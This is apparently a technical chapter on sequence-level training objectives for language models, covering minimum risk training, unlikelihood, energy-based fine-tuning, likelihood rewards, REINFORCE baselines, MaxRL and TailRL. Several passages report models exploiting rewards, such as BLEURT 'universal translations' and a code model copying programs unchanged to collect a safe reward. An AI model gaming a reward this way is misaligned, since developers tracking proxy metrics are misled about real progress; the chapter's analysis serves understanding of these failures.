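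In practice α is far below 1. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) followed Shen and colleagues in setting it to 0.005. Two translations with summed log-probabilities of −10 and −30 differ in probability by a factor of nearly 500 million, but raising both probabilities to the power 0.005 reduces the factor to about 1.1, so the candidates count almost equally. Without this flattening, the most likely candidate would usually determine the risk alone. Shen and colleagues found that 100 samples per sentence were enough, while the lexicons paper used 20.

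Minimum risk training has a degenerate solution of its own. Q depends only on the candidates' probabilities relative to each other, so dividing all three probabilities in the table by a million leaves the risk at 0.418. The remaining probability goes to outputs outside the set, which don't affect the loss. Shen and colleagues always put the target translation into the set, but *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) reports that this can destabilise training. The model learns to give low probability to nearly everything, with slightly more for the target, and the candidates it generates become useless. A developer could detect this by tracking the target's log-probability, which falls even as the risk improves. Edunov and colleagues left the target out of the set.

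### Several losses on one translation task

Edunov and colleagues compared five sequence-level losses on the German–English task, using a much stronger model than MIXER's. The model generated 16 candidates for each source sentence by beam search. In the table, u* is the candidate with the highest BLEU, û is the one the model scores highest, p is a probability adjusted for length, and s is the model's average score per token before it converts scores to probabilities. Δ is a candidate's cost minus the cost of u*.

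| Loss | Formula | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Standard token loss | −Σ log p(token) | 31.78 |
| Token loss with label smoothing | the same, with a penalty for overconfidence | 32.23 |
| Max-margin | max(0, Δ(û) − s(u*) + s(û)) | 32.55 |
| Multi-margin | Σ max(0, Δ(u) − s(u*) + s(u)) | 32.59 |
| Sequence likelihood | −log p(u*) + log Σ p(u) | 32.68 |
| Softmax-margin | −log p(u*) + log Σ exp(s(u) + cost(u)) | 32.71 |
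| Expected risk | Σ Q(u) · cost(u) | 32.84 |

The margin losses require the model to score the best candidate above its rivals, by a wider margin when the rivals are worse. Sequence likelihood makes the best candidate more probable relative to the rest, while expected risk can raise the probability of several good candidates at once. The experiments combined each sequence-level loss with the label-smoothed token loss. Scores varied by about 0.1 between repeated runs, so the improvement of 0.3 to 0.6 over label smoothing is real, but the choice among the five losses makes little difference.

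Other decisions mattered as much. In tests with five candidates, Edunov and colleagues scored 32.45 with expected risk alone and 32.85 when they mixed it with the token loss. Training improved the score by 0.64 points when it started from a label-smoothed model and by 0.33 when it started from an ordinary one, perhaps because the label-smoothed model's less concentrated distribution gives more varied candidates. Generating the candidates once before training, instead of at each step, lowered the score to 32.44 but made training 26 times faster.

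The gains were larger for weaker models. Expected risk added 2.75 points to an older model that scored 23.93, and 0.37 to a strong English–French model that scored 40.58. A better version of the English–French model gained 0.2.

On headlines, each variant of ROUGE improved most when it was the training target, though another variant sometimes fell. Training on ROUGE-1, which counts single words, raised that score from 36.53 to 36.96 but lowered ROUGE-2 from 18.10 to 17.61. A model can include more of the target's words while putting fewer of them in the right order.

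Loss smoothing towards near-target texts avoids the cost of generating candidates. Norouzi and colleagues proposed a version in 2016 under the name reward augmented maximum likelihood. Instead of scoring the model's outputs, it trains the model on altered copies of the target, with more weight on copies that score well:

loss = − Σ w(y) log p(y), with w(y) proportional to exp(score(y) / τ)

Suppose the score is the proportion of matching words and the only altered copies are "on the rug" and "off the mat". At τ = 0.5, "on the mat" gets about half the weight and each altered copy about a quarter. As τ approaches zero, the loss becomes the standard one. Software can differentiate the loss directly because the texts don't depend on the model. But a model that minimises the loss perfectly will write altered texts as often as their weights specify, and word matching gives the harmless "on the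 rug" the same score as the false "off the mat". The model also never trains on its own text, so exposure bias remains.

### Whether the reward is what helps

Choshen and colleagues questioned in 2020 whether such training works for the reason its developers give. They proved that a common form of minimum risk training does not maximise expected reward. They also found that the policy gradient would take impractically long to promote a good translation that the model ranks low, so it helps mainly when the model is already close to the right answer. They suspected that the gains came from a more peaked output distribution, because a constant reward, which does not depend on translation quality, improved their model almost as much as rewarding BLEU did.

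Kiegeland and Kreutzer replied in 2021 with experiments in a wider range of settings, including adaptation to a new kind of text. They reported evidence against the claims about low-ranked translations and peaking, and found that results depended heavily on the amount of exploration and the scaling of the reward.

The older results on headlines fit a position between the two. Training on BLEU raised ROUGE-2 from 13.0 to 15.1, about two-thirds of the gain from training on ROUGE-2 itself, so much of the improvement was not specific to the reward, as Choshen and colleagues would expect. But the content of the reward must have mattered too, because peaking alone can't explain why training on ROUGE-2 lowered BLEU when training on BLEU raised it.

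Overlap rewards have the same weakness in newer models. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B to translate with BLEU as the reward. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the standard loss to example answers, this raised BLEU from 16.0 to 17.6 but lowered COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, from 0.717 to 0.697. Some outputs began with a reasonable translation and then drifted into lists of language names. Supervised fine-tuning before the BLEU training improved the scores to 19.5 BLEU and 0.724 COMET. But when only the best of 16 samples counted, this model scored 0.781 COMET, below the 0.795 from supervised fine-tuning alone, probably because BLEU training had made its outputs less varied.

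### Penalising repeated phrases

A rule can replace the target text when the developer knows what the output should not contain. Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training in 2019 to stop models from repeating themselves. In the sequence-level version, the model continues a prompt, and a program marks every token that belongs to a phrase, for instance of four tokens, that has already appeared in the continuation. The loss lowers the probability of the marked tokens:

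loss = − Σ log(1 − p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

where the sum runs over the marked positions t. A repeated token with a probability of 0.95, like each further " a" in the davinci-002 example, adds 3.0 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.1 only 0.11. The penalty is therefore strongest where the model is stuck in a loop.

This loss needs no policy gradient, even though the model generates the text, because it treats the continuation as fixed and differentiates the probabilities of the marked tokens. It therefore corrects a repetition only where it occurs, and does not raise the probability of an earlier word that would have led the text elsewhere. Welleck and colleagues combined it with the standard loss and reported far fewer repeated phrases in text generated by always choosing the most likely next token, with little harm to ordinary prediction.

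A rule against repeated phrases doesn't measure quality. A string of unrelated words or an empty output has no repeated phrases, so its loss is zero. A model can also avoid the penalty by changing one word in each repetition. The rule penalizes legitimate repetition in names, legal text and program code. The standard loss has to counteract these problems, and a developer who tracks only the repetition rate won't notice when it fails to.

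### Comparing meaning instead of words

A neural network can compare meanings and so give credit for a paraphrase. This fixes BLEU's most obvious fault but introduces others. BLEURT is a translation metric that uses a network trained on human ratings, much like a reward model. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) applied minimum risk training to such metrics and found that some outputs earn a high BLEURT score whatever the source sentence, so a model can learn to give the same output for every input.

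Energy-based fine-tuning, the method that Jelassi and colleagues propose, compares averages instead of grading each output alone. Let φ(u) be a list of numbers, or features, that a frozen network computes from the prompt and a continuation u. The loss for one prompt is the squared distance between two averages:

loss = ‖ average φ(model's continuations) − average φ(true continuations) ‖²

The frozen network is a copy of the model from before training. A step begins with a passage from the data, cut at some point, so that the first part serves as the prompt and the next eight tokens as the true continuation t. The model writes several continuations of its own, u₁ to uₙ. The frozen network reads each of them after the prompt, and the features are its internal activations at the last token, taken a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through its layers. Each continuation then gets the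 reward

rⱼ = 2 φ(uⱼ)·φ(t) − 2/(n − 1) · Σ φ(uⱼ)·φ(uₖ)

where the sum runs over the other continuations and the dot measures how closely two lists of features align. The policy gradient then updates the model's weights. Many cuts of the same passage run in parallel to save time.

The first term rewards outputs that resemble the true text, and the second penalises outputs that resemble the model's other outputs, which prevents collapse onto one safe continuation. In the earlier example of one dull output and 90 less probable ordinary ones, if the features only identified each output, the first term alone would be an exact-match score, which favours always writing the dull output. With both terms, the loss is 0 for a model that matches the data distribution, 0.82 for one that always writes the dull output, and 1.00 for one that always writes the same ordinary output.

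This protection depends on the features. In the earlier example of "New York" and "Los Angeles", suppose the features only count words. A model that writes "New Angeles" and "Los York" equally often has exactly the right averages and a loss of zero. Jelassi and colleagues prove that the loss has the right optimum if the features are rich enough for matching averages to imply matching distributions. They conjecture that their features come close to this. In the experiments they also rescaled the features ("whitening") and adjusted the reward to compensate, so the proof does not cover exactly what they ran.

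They tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on programming questions, and on Llama-3.2-1B, trained on translations. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning and with training with a verifier reward, which was a pass on all unit tests for programs and BLEU for translations. The table gives each method's best result when training began from the base model.

| Method | Programs correct, one greedy answer | Programs correct, any of 16 | Token loss on held-out code | Translation COMET |
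|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.644 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.717 |
| Verifier reward | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.697 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.725 |

The verifier reward had a small advantage when the test sampled one program after a round of supervised fine-tuning, with 52.9% correct against 50.8%. On raw GitHub code, which has no tests to pass, energy-based fine-tuning solved 54.8% of problems and supervised fine-tuning solved 50.4%. Gains on one coding test were similar for models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

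Surprisingly, supervised fine-tuning ended with a higher token loss on held-out code than energy-based fine-tuning, even though it directly minimises that loss on the training data. The best energy-based runs included a small share of the standard loss, but energy-based fine-tuning without it still reached about 0.25. Jelassi and colleagues explain this by showing that their rescaled loss approximates a sequence-level cross-entropy when the model is close to the data. That accounts for why the two losses agree, but not why energy-based fine-tuning reaches a lower token loss. The advantage must come from how training proceeds or how well the result generalises.

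Replacing the frozen network's weights with random ones did only modest harm, and using a 7-billion-parameter network brought no benefit. Much of the gain may therefore come from comparing the model's own continuations with real text, whether or not the features capture meaning. The method is slower per step than supervised fine-tuning. The tests go up to only 7 billion parameters and eight-token continuations, although the match with the data also improved on longer outputs.

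Hwang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction*, use a simpler comparison for models that compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. Errors in such a memory can build up as the model writes, and the standard loss does not test for this. Their method, REFINE, divides a long text into equal chunks and picks a position in each, favouring places where the next token is uncertain. The model writes k tokens from there, and the reward is the average similarity between its internal states and those for the true text:

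reward = (1/k) Σ cos(hⱼ, hⱼ*)

where hⱼ is the internal state at the jth written token, hⱼ* the state at the jth true token, and cos is 1 when the two point in the same direction. A variant for memorising a given document adds the proportion of tokens that match exactly. The standard loss stays in the mix throughout.

A 760-million-parameter model scored 14.7 and 17.2 on two tests of question answering over long documents after continued training with REFINE, compared with 13.2 and 16.2 after continued training with the standard loss. Hwang and colleagues report an 8.5% improvement, which is the relative change in the average of the two scores. Applying REFINE again at later stages of training, and on the test prompt itself, raised the scores to 27.0 and 23.0.

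REFINE has no term for variety, so in principle the best strategy is to write whatever is closest to the true continuations on average. It also compares states position by position. An extra word near the start, as in "on the soft mat", misaligns every later word with its counterpart and lowers the reward even if the meaning is fine.

### The probability of a known answer

For many questions, a developer has a correct answer but no program that can recognise the same answer in different words. The model can then write its reasoning, and the software appends the known answer in place of the model's own and computes the probability the model assigns to it. The reward is higher when the reasoning makes the known answer more probable. Scoring takes one pass through the model and needs no verifier.

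The most direct reward is the probability of the whole known answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. This equals the chance that a sampled answer would match the known one exactly, so on average it gives the same reward as exact matching, with less noise. Zhou and colleagues (2025) used it under the name VeriFree. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean of the token probabilities instead. The table compares the product, the mean and the log-probability on an example from *RLPR*, in which two pieces of reasoning differ only in the probability they give the first of three answer tokens.

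| Reward | Formula | Tokens at 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | Tokens at 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Log-probability | log p₁ + … + log pₙ | −5.07 | −3.46 |

One improbable token, perhaps just a synonym, changes the product of the token probabilities by a factor of five but barely changes their mean. Length is a bigger problem for the product. If an answer has 100 tokens and one piece of reasoning gives each a probability of 0.90 while another gives each 0.91, the products are about 0.00003 and 0.00008. The second piece of reasoning is three times as good by this measure, but training works on differences between rewards, and a difference of 0.00005 has almost no effect on the model. The log-probabilities are −10.5 and −9.4, a difference of 1.1. The logarithm turns ratios into differences, so the training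 signal doesn't vanish when the probabilities are tiny.

Yu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 55.4% on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, when trained with the mean, but 33.5% when trained with the product, which is below the 41.4% it scored before training. Training with the mean gave an average of 53.6% on seven tests, compared with 52.6% for training with a rule-based verifier. Yu and colleagues also subtract the score that the answer gets without any reasoning, so that the model isn't rewarded just because an answer is easy to predict. They drop questions on which all rollouts score about the same.

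The mean can hide an error when one token decides whether an answer is right. For example, every token in a 20-token answer might have probability 0.90. If the reasoning points to the wrong number and the deciding token falls to 0.01, the mean drops by only 0.045, and raising each of the other 19 tokens by 0.05 more than makes up for it. Yu and colleagues checked their reward against human judgements on 50 general and 50 mathematical questions. On the general questions, it separated right from wrong answers better than either a rule-based or a trained verifier. The answers came from a model that had not been trained on the reward, so the test doesn't show how well the reward separates right from wrong answers once a model has learned to exploit it.

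*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models. On mathematics problems with short answers, the rewards all worked about equally well. Llama's greedy accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 17.1% to 42.7% with a reward for correct answers, 44.2% with the product, 44.0% with the mean and 43.3% with the log-probability. The product does no harm here because the answers are only a few tokens long. Zhou and colleagues likewise restricted VeriFree to answers of at most seven tokens.

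Unlike the product, the log-probability strongly penalizes a model for giving the right answer a very low probability. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 gets almost the same reward under the product as one that gives it 0.0001, but under the log-probability its reward is 4.6 higher. A model trained with the log-probability therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer. In the Llama test on MATH, perplexity on the known answers was 2.2 with the log-probability, 7.1 with the product and 13.9 with the correctness reward. However, spreading probability this way lowers accuracy when the model samples its answer instead of taking the most likely tokens, because it sometimes draws one of the alternatives. Sampled accuracy was 34.7% with the log-probability and 41.4% with either the product or the correctness reward.

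On long answers such as proofs, the models learned almost nothing when the reward was the product of the token probabilities, as the arithmetic predicts. Using the log-probability worked as well as supervised fine-tuning, but the reasoning before the answer nearly disappeared. Llama's reasoning before a proof shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, including formatting, and never recovered. The mean reward had the same effect. With no reasoning left to reward, the method amounts to supervised fine-tuning that uses more compute. The perplexity curve looks normal throughout, so the collapse is visible only in the length of the reasoning.

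Kwiatkowski and colleagues trace the start of the collapse to a correlation in the untrained models, in which shorter reasoning tends to go with a higher log-probability for the known answer. On mathematics problems with short answers, the length also dipped at first but then recovered. A bonus for longer reasoning and a stronger KL penalty prevented the dip but made the results worse. Teaching the model beforehand to write answers after reasoning kept the length stable, but the results only matched those of supervised fine-tuning. They note that Tang and colleagues surpassed supervised fine-tuning on long answers in 2025, using a related reward and about ten times as much training. That reward was the logarithm of the answer's average probability over several pieces of reasoning.

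## The policy gradient and how it relates to maximum likelihood

The policy gradient estimates how a model's average reward changes with its parameters, even though the reward for sampled text cannot be differentiated directly. When the reward depends only on whether an output is right or wrong, following it amounts to maximum likelihood training on the model's own correct outputs, with most of the weight on prompts the model already answers well.

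Suppose a judge scores answers to "Where is the cat?", giving a reward of 1 to "on the mat" and "on the rug" and 0 to everything else. In the earlier example, the model gives these two answers probabilities of 0.10 and 0.14, so the expected reward is 0.24. A single rollout earns either 1 or 0, but the expected reward varies smoothly with the weights. If training raises the probability of "on" as the first word from 0.50 to 0.51, the expected reward rises to about 0.245.

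Calculating the expected reward exactly would require summing over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 10¹²⁸ outputs of 32 tokens, so training has to estimate the gradient from a few sampled outputs.

### The REINFORCE estimator

Williams published the standard estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Let p(u) be the probability of an output u, r(u) its reward, and ∇ the gradient with respect to the weights. The derivation takes four lines:

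∇ expected reward = ∇ Σ p(u) r(u)

= Σ r(u) ∇p(u)

= Σ p(u) r(u) ∇log p(u)

≈ (1/N) Σᵢ r(uᵢ) ∇log p(uᵢ)

The second line holds because the reward of a given output does not depend on the weights. The third uses the rule ∇log p(u) = ∇p(u) / p(u). The sum now weights each output by its probability, so it is an average over the model's outputs. The last line replaces this average with one over N rollouts. The reward enters only as a number, so it can come from a program, a person or another model.

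By the chain rule, each rollout's contribution splits into one term per token:

r(u) ∇log p(u) = Σₜ r(u) ∇log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Every token gets the same weight, r(u). If a 500-token solution reaches the right answer after making a mistake and correcting it, training raises the probability of the mistake as much as that of the correction.

Apart from the weight, this is the gradient the standard loss would give if the rollout were a target text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls REINFORCE "reward-weighted maximum likelihood" for this reason. In code, a developer multiplies the rollout's summed log-probability by its reward, reverses the sign and differentiates the result, treating the text and the reward as fixed. This stand-in loss does not necessarily fall as the model improves, so developers watch the mean reward instead.

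### Baselines

REINFORCE's gradient estimates are correct on average but noisy. Suppose a model chooses between answers A and B with probability 0.5 each, and one weight controls the choice. Raising this weight increases log p(A) at a rate of 0.5 and lowers log p(B) at the same rate. If A has a reward of 11 and B has a reward of 10, the true gradient of the expected reward is 0.25. A single rollout gives an estimate of 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 if the model samples A, and 10 × (−0.5) = −5 if it samples B. These average to 0.25, but each is about twenty times too large in magnitude, and the estimate from B has the wrong sign.

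Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from both rewards leaves 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The estimate is then 0.25 whichever answer the model picks. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

A baseline b doesn't change the expected gradient, because the term it adds averages to zero:

Σ p(u) b ∇log p(u) = b Σ ∇p(u) = b ∇ Σ p(u) = b ∇1 = 0

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward doesn't change the expected policy gradient, because the probabilities of all outputs always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof requires that b not depend on the rollout whose reward it adjusts.

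The choice of baseline does affect the noise. *PACER* (2026), a paper on inferring causes from data, gives the variance of the estimate as

E[(r − b)² ‖∇log p‖²] − ‖∇ expected reward‖²

Only the term on the left contains b, and it is smallest when b is the average reward weighted by the squared length of each output's gradient. Developers usually use the plain mean reward instead, which is easier to compute.

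### Four rollouts with one success

Suppose the model writes four rollouts for a prompt, and they earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The table shows each token's weight under different baselines.

| Baseline | Tokens of the correct rollout | Tokens of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Mean of all four rewards | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Mean of the other three rewards | 1 | −0.33 |

Without a baseline, the wrong rollouts contribute nothing to the update. With one, training also lowers their probabilities directly.

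The mean reward of all four rollouts breaks the condition in the proof, because it includes the reward of the rollout it adjusts. This does little harm. Each advantage is exactly three-quarters of what it would be with the mean of the other three, so the expected gradient shrinks by a quarter but keeps its direction. RLOO, a common version of REINFORCE, avoids the shrinkage by using the mean of the others.

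If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time fails all four attempts 96% of the time.

### Expected reward when only one text is right

Suppose the reward is 1 for an exact match with a target text and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then the target's probability p, and its gradient is

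∇p = p ∇log p

The gradient of the standard loss is −∇log p, so gradient descent follows ∇log p. The expected-reward gradient points in the same direction but is p times as large. For a target with a probability of 0.5, it is half as large. For the 32-token story opening that davinci-002 gave a summed log-probability of −35.3, p is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

A gradient estimated from rollouts is exactly zero until one of them matches the target text. At a million rollouts per second, the first match would take about 68 years on average. The standard loss gives the full gradient from one pass over the target text, because the model doesn't have to generate that text first.

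*GFT* (2026) states the same relation in reverse, showing that supervised fine-tuning has the gradient of an exact-match reward in which each match is weighted by 1/p, where p is the model's probability of producing the target. For the story opening, a match would occur about once in every 2 × 10¹⁵ rollouts and earn a reward of about 2 × 10¹⁵. The average gradient is correct, but no one could estimate it by sampling because matches are so rare.

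This is why reward training starts from a pretrained model, as in MIXER. Pretraining alone isn't enough, since davinci-002 was pretrained too. Many different outputs must also be able to earn the reward, as they can when only the final answer is checked.

### A loss between the two objectives

Gushchin, Baranchuk and Korotin (2026), in *Alpha Diffusion Language Models*, connect the two objectives with a single loss on the probability p of a whole target text:

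loss = (1 − pᵃ) / a

As a approaches 0, the loss becomes −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the whole target sequence and log p is the sum of its token log-probabilities. At a = 1, the loss is 1 − p, and minimising it maximises the expected number of exact matches. For any a, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of −log p multiplied by pᵃ, so a larger a gives less weight to improbable targets.

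The best model also changes with a. For a below 1, the loss is lowest when the model gives each output a probability proportional to its probability in the data raised to the power 1/(1 − a). The table shows this for the earlier example, where one dull output makes up 10% of the data and 90 ordinary outputs make up 1% each.

| a | Weight on the 32-token story opening | Dull output's share in the best model |
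|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 53% |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 100% |

Moving from log-probability towards exact matching therefore makes rare texts harder to learn and pushes the model towards its most probable output. Gushchin and colleagues start from a pretrained model because the loss gives little weight to texts to which the model assigns low probability.

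They also tested the loss on masked diffusion language models. Unlike the left-to-right models discussed so far, a diffusion model begins with hidden tokens and fills in many of them at once, predicting each position separately. It can therefore mix parts of different answers, like the prediction heads that produced "New Angeles". In one example, the valid texts are "I am", "he is" and "she is". Under the standard loss, the best such model writes ungrammatical combinations 48% of the time. At a = 1, it always writes "I am". At a = 0.5, it writes only "he is" or "she is", so an intermediate value can prevent ungrammatical combinations without limiting the model to one output.

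The gain was large when the model had to generate answers quickly. A model that ran only four times per answer solved 34.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Applying the same loss to each token separately gave at most 19.9%, and continuing with a much smaller *a* gave 8.1%. With sixteen runs per answer, the setting that was best with four runs reached 40.6%, while a smaller *a* reached 49.2%. Each figure comes from one training run.

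These results don't show that the loss would help a left-to-right model, which already takes earlier tokens into account when it predicts the next one. In such a model, the loss would mainly concentrate probability on likely outputs. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a similar token-level method for left-to-right models, DFT, which multiplies each token's loss by p, the probability the model gives that token. This gives the gradient of 1 − p for each token, so DFT corresponds to a = 1 applied one token at a time.

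### Maximum likelihood for correct answers

Most problems have many correct outputs, so let p now stand for the probability that a rollout is correct, whatever its reasoning or wording. Training on a right-or-wrong reward maximises the average of p over all prompts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proposes a method called MaxRL, which maximises the average of log p instead.

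Expected reward and maximum likelihood weight the same improvement differently. Raising the success rate p from 1% to 2% adds 0.01 to the expected reward, as does raising it from 50% to 51%. The first change adds 0.69 to log p, while the second adds only 0.02.

Tajwar and colleagues expand the logarithm as a series:

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

The quantity (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k rollouts all fail. The first term, −(1 − p), is the expected reward minus 1, so ordinary reward training maximises a first-order approximation of log p. The approximation is good near p = 1 but poor for hard problems, where p is small. At p = 0.5 the first term is −0.50 and log p is −0.69, while at p = 0.01 they are −0.99 and −4.61. Maximising the later terms raises the chance that the model solves the problem at least once in two attempts, three attempts and so on.

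The change to the estimator is small. Dividing the REINFORCE gradient by p gives

∇log p = Σ p(u) r(u) ∇log p(u) / p

where p(u) is the probability of the output u. This is the average of ∇log p(u) over correct outputs only. With N rollouts of which K are correct, REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the correct ones and divides by N. MaxRL divides by K, and makes no update when K is 0.

The chance of at least one success among N rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so on average MaxRL follows

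[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] ∇log p

This is exactly the gradient of the first N terms of the series. More rollouts therefore bring MaxRL's objective closer to log p, while in REINFORCE they only reduce the noise in the gradient estimate.

In practice, Tajwar and colleagues also subtract the mean reward from each reward and divide the result by the mean. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the advantages are 3, −1, −1 and −1, four times those of REINFORCE with the same baseline. For rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the advantages are only a third larger than those of REINFORCE.

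### Prompts solved 1% and 50% of the time

Tajwar and colleagues compare the methods by how strongly each weights ∇p, the gradient of a prompt's success rate. GRPO, a widely used variant of the policy gradient, divides advantages by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. The table gives the weights for a hard prompt and a moderate one.

| Objective | Weight on ∇p | Solved 1% of the time | Solved 50% of the time | Ratio |
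|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1 / √(p(1 − p)) | 10.1 | 2 | 5 |
| MaxRL, first 16 terms | (1 − (1 − p)¹⁶) / p | 14.9 | 2 | 7 |
| Log-probability of success | 1 / p | 100 | 2 | 50 |

The moderate prompt influences the update more than the hard one, even though the top row gives them equal weights, because ∇p equals p times ∇log p. Correct rollouts occur 50 times as often for the moderate prompt, so they contribute 50 times as much to the update. Maximising log p cancels this advantage. With 16 rollouts, MaxRL cancels only part of it, because 85% of the groups for the hard prompt contain no correct rollout.

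GRPO also gives extra weight to easy prompts. A prompt solved 99% of the time gets a weight of 10.1, the same as one solved 1% of the time. Tajwar and colleagues suspect this is one reason GRPO makes models' outputs less varied.

### Experiments with MaxRL

Image classification allows a direct check because the exact gradient of log p can be computed. Tajwar and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and treated each guessed label as a rollout. With enough guesses per image, MaxRL closely followed ordinary cross-entropy training. REINFORCE made little progress from its low initial success rate, even with very many guesses.

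They also trained a 3-million-parameter transformer to find paths through a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. On GSM8K, where a 360-million-parameter model was trained on the same problems up to 50 times, RLOO and GRPO reached their best accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly at first but overtook them at around 30 passes and kept improving.

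The largest tests used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 rollouts each. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four sets of test problems. The bigger difference was in coverage, the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct. MaxRL improved coverage over both the starting model and the GRPO model in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL for the same result. That saving is realistic for programs with good tests or for formal proofs, but a user who can't recognise the correct attempt gets little from it.

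### Whether log p is the best target

In *RL2ML*, Zheng (May 2026) questioned whether getting closer to log p is always better. Zheng weights ∇p by 1/pᵍ, where g = 0 gives expected reward, g = 1 gives log p, and higher values favour hard prompts even more. This is the same family as the loss (1 − pᵃ)/a, with a = 1 − g. Gushchin and colleagues apply it to the probability of one target text, while Zheng applies it to the probability of any correct output.

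When one of four rollouts succeeds, Zheng's estimator multiplies the correct rollout's gradient by 0.25 at g = 0, by 0.55 at g = 0.5, by 1 at g = 1 and by 2.5 at g = 2. Part of an apparent gain from a higher g may therefore come from larger updates. Zheng corrects for this by comparing updates of equal length and shows that the best g can then be below 1. If developers judge a model by average accuracy, a percentage point gained on a hard prompt counts the same as one gained on an easy prompt and may be harder to achieve. A higher g also makes the update noisier, because the update then depends heavily on groups with only one or two correct rollouts. Zheng relies on derivations and illustrative curves, so how much this matters in real training is an open question.

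In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) used the link to likelihood to merge reward training with ordinary training. They point out that a MaxRL update is the standard loss applied to the model's own correct outputs. REINFORCE fits the same outputs but samples prompts in proportion to their success rates.

Their trainer combines correct rollouts, weighted as in MaxRL, with ordinary text under a single loss. In a mathematics test with a 0.76-billion-parameter model, about 2% of the tokens came from ordinary text. REINFORCE reached higher accuracy in this test, while MaxRL reached higher coverage. REINFORCE also did better on held-out text and two sets of science questions. These results support MaxRL less strongly than the earlier experiments did, and they come from a team that includes Tajwar. MaxRL's advantage in coverage has been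 more consistent across experiments than its advantage in accuracy.

### What the likelihood view leaves out

The log-likelihood of success, log p, is highest when every rollout is correct, so a model can maximise it by always writing the same correct solution. The standard loss instead requires the model to match a whole distribution. Cross-entropy and MaxRL agree on ImageNet because each image has one right label, but for open-ended prompts, maximising log p does not by itself preserve variety.

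The equivalence between supervised training and the policy gradient also has limits. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) cautions that the gradients match at the current weights, but this does not make the two objectives equal. It also notes that the contexts are still teacher-forced, so rewriting the standard loss as a policy gradient does not reduce exposure bias.

MaxRL requires rewards of 0 or 1, but many useful rewards have values in between. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to these rewards by treating each possible reward level as a pass mark. Its method, TailRL, maximises the average log-probability of exceeding a pass mark chosen at random. For each mark, the rollouts above it share one unit of credit equally. If four rollouts earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the best one gets a weight of 0.67 and the two that earn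 0.5 get 0.17 each, a ratio of four to one. In REINFORCE without a baseline, the ratio is two to one.

In one test of TailRL, Qwen3-1.7B had to rewrite slow C++ programs to run faster. The reward was the speedup if the new program passed its tests and 0 otherwise. The obvious degenerate solution was to copy the original program unchanged, which earned a safe reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of rollouts were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and only 2.1% were correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO soon copied nearly every program. Over 98% of their rollouts passed the tests, but the mean reward settled just below 1. With TailRL, fewer rollouts passed, but the mean reward reached 2.92.

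TailRL achieved a higher expected reward, the quantity that GRPO and RLOO are supposed to maximise, so copying was not the best solution by that measure. The other methods settled on copying because safe copies were common and fast programs were rare. Once the model stopped writing risky programs, it had no examples of them left to learn from. A developer who watched only the share of passed tests would have thought the training had succeeded.

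If the reward can be wrong, log p is the log-probability that an output is accepted, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. For a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time, 83% of accepted rollouts are wrong, compared with 5% for a prompt it solves half the time. With equal numbers of both prompts, 13% of the total weight on accepted rollouts goes to wrong answers under expected reward. Under log p, which gives the two prompts equal influence, 44% does. By emphasizing rare successes, MaxRL therefore also emphasizes the prompts whose accepted answers are most likely to be wrong.

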